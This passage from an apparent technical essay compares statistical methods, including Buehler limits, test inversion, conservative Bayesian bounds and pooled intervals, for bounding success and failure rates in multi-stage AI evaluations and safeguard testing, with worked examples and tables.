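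Large-sample theory supports the method but does not guarantee coverage in small samples. Sugasawa (2026), in *Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting*, makes the calculation faster by reweighting one set of posterior draws, and extends it to hierarchical models. When there are several unknowns, this version calibrates the average coverage of their intervals, so an individual interval may still have poor coverage.

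The larger problem is that the posterior is in the wrong place. After a perfect record on ten stages, every resample within the stages is also perfect. If the observed end-to-end rate of 100% is used as the true value, no equal-tailed interval contains it, whatever the interval's level or spread. Sugasawa's version uses the posterior mean instead, which every interval contains, so the estimated coverage is 100%.

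In simulations with a 99% success rate at each stage, the evaluator would have to publish a 99.99999997% credible interval to reach 95% coverage. After a perfect record, that interval runs from 1.8% to 95.6%, which is too wide to be useful. It would still miss the true value for a model that is closer to perfect. No level below 100% is enough for every model, because the upper end of the interval always stays below 100%.

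The right level also depends on the true success rates, which the evaluator doesn't know. With ten equally good set-ups, the interval for the highest rate needs a level of 99.99997%, but if one set-up is far better than the rest, 95% is enough. Observed rates are usually more spread out than true ones, so simulating at the observed rates will usually give a level that is too low.

### Inverting a test

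Test inversion tests candidate values of a quantity, such as the end-to-end success rate, and excludes those that the test rejects. Many combinations of stage rates give the same end-to-end rate, so the evaluator excludes a candidate only if the test rejects every combination that produces it. The interval then contains the true value at least 95% of the time, whatever the stage rates are.

Robert Buehler applied this idea to the product of two success rates in 1957. Li (2026), in *Certified computation of Buehler confidence limits for system reliability*, gives an example from reliability testing. A system works only if both its components work. One component passed all six of its tests and the other all eight. For a 90% lower limit on the system's reliability:

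1. Rank all possible test results from the weakest evidence of reliability to the strongest. Here the ranking uses the product of the observed success rates, so the actual result ranks highest.
2. For each pair of true rates r₁ and r₂, calculate the probability of a result ranked at least as high as the actual one. Here it is r₁⁶r₂⁸.
3. Discard every pair for which this probability is 10% or less.
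4. Report the smallest product r₁r₂ among the remaining pairs.

For a fixed product R, r₁⁶r₂⁸ is largest when r₂ is 1, and then it equals R⁶. Buehler's limit is therefore 0.1^(1/6), or 68.1%. The simpler method multiplies the 95% lower limits for each component, which gives 41.7%. Both methods guarantee at least 90% coverage. Buehler's limit is the highest possible for its ranking, among limits that never fall as the evidence gets stronger.

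The same method works for the ten-stage chain. After a perfect record, the 97.5% lower limit is 0.025^(1/10), or 69.2%, and the upper limit is 100%. The next table compares the 95% intervals for end-to-end success:

| Method | Interval after a perfect record | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Independent uniform priors | 21% to 65% | 0% at 99% per stage |
| Uniform prior on the product | 71% to 99.8% | 92% at 99% per stage |
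| Independent uniform priors, level raised | 1.8% to 95.6% | at least 95% at 99% per stage |
| Buehler limits | 69% to 100% | at least 95% at all rates |
| Product of separate stage limits | 0.25% to 100% | at least 95% at all rates |

Guaranteed coverage therefore adds only about three percentage points to the width of the interval from a uniform prior on the product.

The ranking can matter much more than this. Suppose all ten trials fail at each of two stages. If the evaluator ranks results by the product of the observed rates, this result ties with every other result that has no successes in at least one stage. The 95% upper limit on the chance of passing both stages is then 25.9%, no better than the limit for a single stage. Ranking by the total number of successes gives 1.9%. The bound of about 1 in 16,600 for the Gemini models' forty failures follows from the same kind of ranking.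 The evaluator must choose the ranking before seeing the results, because choosing the most convenient limit afterwards would invalidate the coverage guarantee.

Martin (2023), in *Valid and efficient imprecise-probabilistic inference with partial priors, III. Marginalization*, gives a general way to rank candidate values of the quantity of interest. For each value, one finds the nuisance parameters that best fit the data and takes the ratio of that fit to the best fit overall. Martin shows that ranking by this ratio keeps the coverage guarantee and usually gives more precise answers than methods that aren't tailored to the quantity of interest.

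The worst case may also occur at rates that the data have practically ruled out. The limit of 25.9% comes from a model that always passes one stage, even though the tested model failed that stage in all ten attempts. Berger and Boos proposed a remedy in 1994, which *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* (2019) describes for differences, ratios and odds ratios. The evaluator searches for the worst case only within a confidence set for the unknown rates, and adds the chance that the set misses them to the error rate. With a 99.9% confidence set, 4.9% of the total 5% error rate remains for the test itself. Each stage's rate can then be at most 53%, and the limit falls from 25.9% to 13.9%.

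With this restriction, the p-value may be only slightly larger than it would be if the nuisance parameter were known. In an example from *Randomization Inference for Treatment Effect Variation* (2014), searching a 99.9% confidence set gives a p-value of 0.17, compared with 0.16 when the parameter is known. But the search can require a lot of computation. In *Monte Carlo method for constructing confidence intervals* (2022), physicists on the NOvA neutrino experiment tested 1,331 combinations of nuisance parameters and ran separate simulations for each.

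An incomplete search can make coverage fall below the stated level. In Li's two-component example, a search that stopped at rates of 85% and 85% would report a lower limit of 72.25%. If the true rates are 80% and 90%, their product is 72%, and coverage is at most 88.7%. Li's algorithm avoids this by reporting a value that is provably no higher than the exact limit. It took a few thousandths of a second on this example, but Li's tests cover at most two components, and how much computation it needs in higher dimensions is still an open problem.

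The interval given by Buehler limits can also, oddly, get longer as the estimated reliability rises. *A comment on Buehler optimal confidence bounds for series systems reliability* (1991) gives examples. For ratios, an interval with guaranteed coverage must sometimes have no upper limit.

### A bound over a class of priors

An evaluator may have useful prior information but not enough to specify a full prior distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference, developed for safety-critical systems such as nuclear protection software, requires only a partial statement of belief. It gives the least favourable posterior probability that any prior consistent with that statement could produce.

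Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, apply it to self-driving cars. Suppose the assessor believes with probability θ that the failure rate is at most a target ε. After n trials without a failure, the posterior probability that the rate is at most b, for any b above ε, is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ].

The worst prior puts probability θ exactly at ε and the rest just above b, where failures are as rare as they can be while the claim is still false.

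Suppose an AI developer is 90% confident that a safeguard fails in at most 1 in 100,000 uses, and 1,000 tests produce no failures. Setting the expression to 95% gives an upper bound of 0.076%. The bound rises to 0.295% if the prior confidence is 50%, and to 0.51% if it is 10%. The Clopper–Pearson bound, which uses no prior information, is 0.30%. Scholz (2007) prefers Clopper–Pearson for accidents and other rare events in *Confidence Bounds & Intervals for Parameters*, and treats any excess coverage as an added precaution.

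If 90% of comparable safeguards meet the target, at most 5% of the bounds published after 1,000 tests without a failure will be too low. This guarantee holds across comparable safeguards, not at each fixed failure rate. If this safeguard fails in 0.1% of uses, 37% of 1,000-test evaluations will have no failures and report a bound of 0.076%, which is too low. The bound is lower than the Clopper–Pearson bound only because it assumes the 90% figure, so the developer needs good evidence for that figure.

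Zhao and colleagues give the same comparison for fatal accidents. To be 95% confident that a car is as safe as human drivers, an assessor who starts out 90% confident that it is 100 times safer needs 69 million miles without a fatality, while one who starts out 10% confident needs 476 million. Classical statistics requires 275 million. No amount of driving can support a bound below the target ε, because the assessor has not specified how likely different rates below ε are.

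Assessing a successor model raises the same question as assessing a new version of a car. If the old version drove 69 million miles without a fatality and the assessor is 99% confident that the new one is no worse, the new one needs another 19 million miles. If the assessor is only 80% confident, it needs 170 million, more than the old version drove.

The worst prior depends on the quantity being bounded, and Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing it to bound another quantity leads to unjustified optimism. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, study the chance that software will have no failures in its next 46 uses. A uniform prior requires 4,602 uses without a failure to put this chance at 99%. If the assessor accepts only the probabilities that the uniform prior gives to three ranges of failure rates,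 the requirement rises to 46,861 uses. With only two ranges, a single failure reduces the guaranteed chance to zero, however many successes there are.

Researchers have begun to apply sets of priors to language models, as in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025). Researchers also use conservative Bayesian bounds to plan gradual deployment. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a scheme by Bishop and colleagues in which evidence from each stage of safe operation supports a stronger prediction for the next.

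### Pooled intervals with a coverage guarantee

If each task in a pooled model needs its own coverage guarantee, Yu and Hoff's method keeps coverage the same for every task. The interval contains every candidate value that a test with a 5% error rate does not reject, and the test divides that error unevenly between high and low results. For a candidate well above the group average, the test puts most of the error on low results, so a result near the average excludes that candidate more easily than it would under an even split. The division depends on the candidate and not on the task's own result, so coverage stays at 95%.

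Suppose results on the other tasks suggest that success rates barely differ between tasks. A task with an average result then gets an interval that extends 1.645 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96, making it 16% narrower. A task with an unusually high result gets a wider interval that extends down towards the group average. Across tasks, the intervals are narrower on average.

Armstrong and colleagues give a weaker guarantee but keep more of the benefit of pooling. They use the usual pooled estimate and widen the interval enough for 95% average coverage under any distribution of true values. For a fixed set of tasks, coverage averaged over the tasks is therefore at least 95%, but coverage for an individual task may be lower.

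The next table shows how much wider the correction makes the interval when a task's standard error equals the standard deviation of true values across tasks. The robust interval assumes only that the analyst knows the mean and spread of these true values.

| Interval | Width relative to the task's own interval | Coverage for an average task | Coverage three deviations above average |
|---|---|---|---|
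| Task's own trials only | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Standard pooled | 71% | 99% | 41% |
| Robust pooled | 83% | 99.9% | 60% |
| Constant coverage | narrower on average | 95% | 95% |

The robust interval is a good choice for summarising a whole suite of tasks. If a safety decision depends on one exceptional task, an interval with constant coverage is better. Both methods assume that estimates are roughly normally distributed, so neither guarantee holds exactly for a task with one or two successes in ten trials.

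### What medical regulators require

In its 2010 guidance on Bayesian trials of medical devices, the US Food and Drug Administration asks companies to simulate a planned trial and report its frequentist operating characteristics, including how often it would wrongly declare an ineffective device successful. If that error rate is too high, the company can require a higher posterior probability before declaring success, which is a form of level calibration.

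The guidance also says that a looser limit on false positives may be appropriate when a trial uses prior information. The usual limit is calculated as if the effect were exactly zero, even if earlier studies make that unlikely, so enforcing it in full can remove most of the benefit of using those studies. In the safeguard example, requiring 95% coverage at every failure rate would raise the bound from 0.076% back to 0.30%. An exception is reasonable if the 90% prior confidence comes from the records of many comparable safeguards, but not if it is only the developer's opinion.
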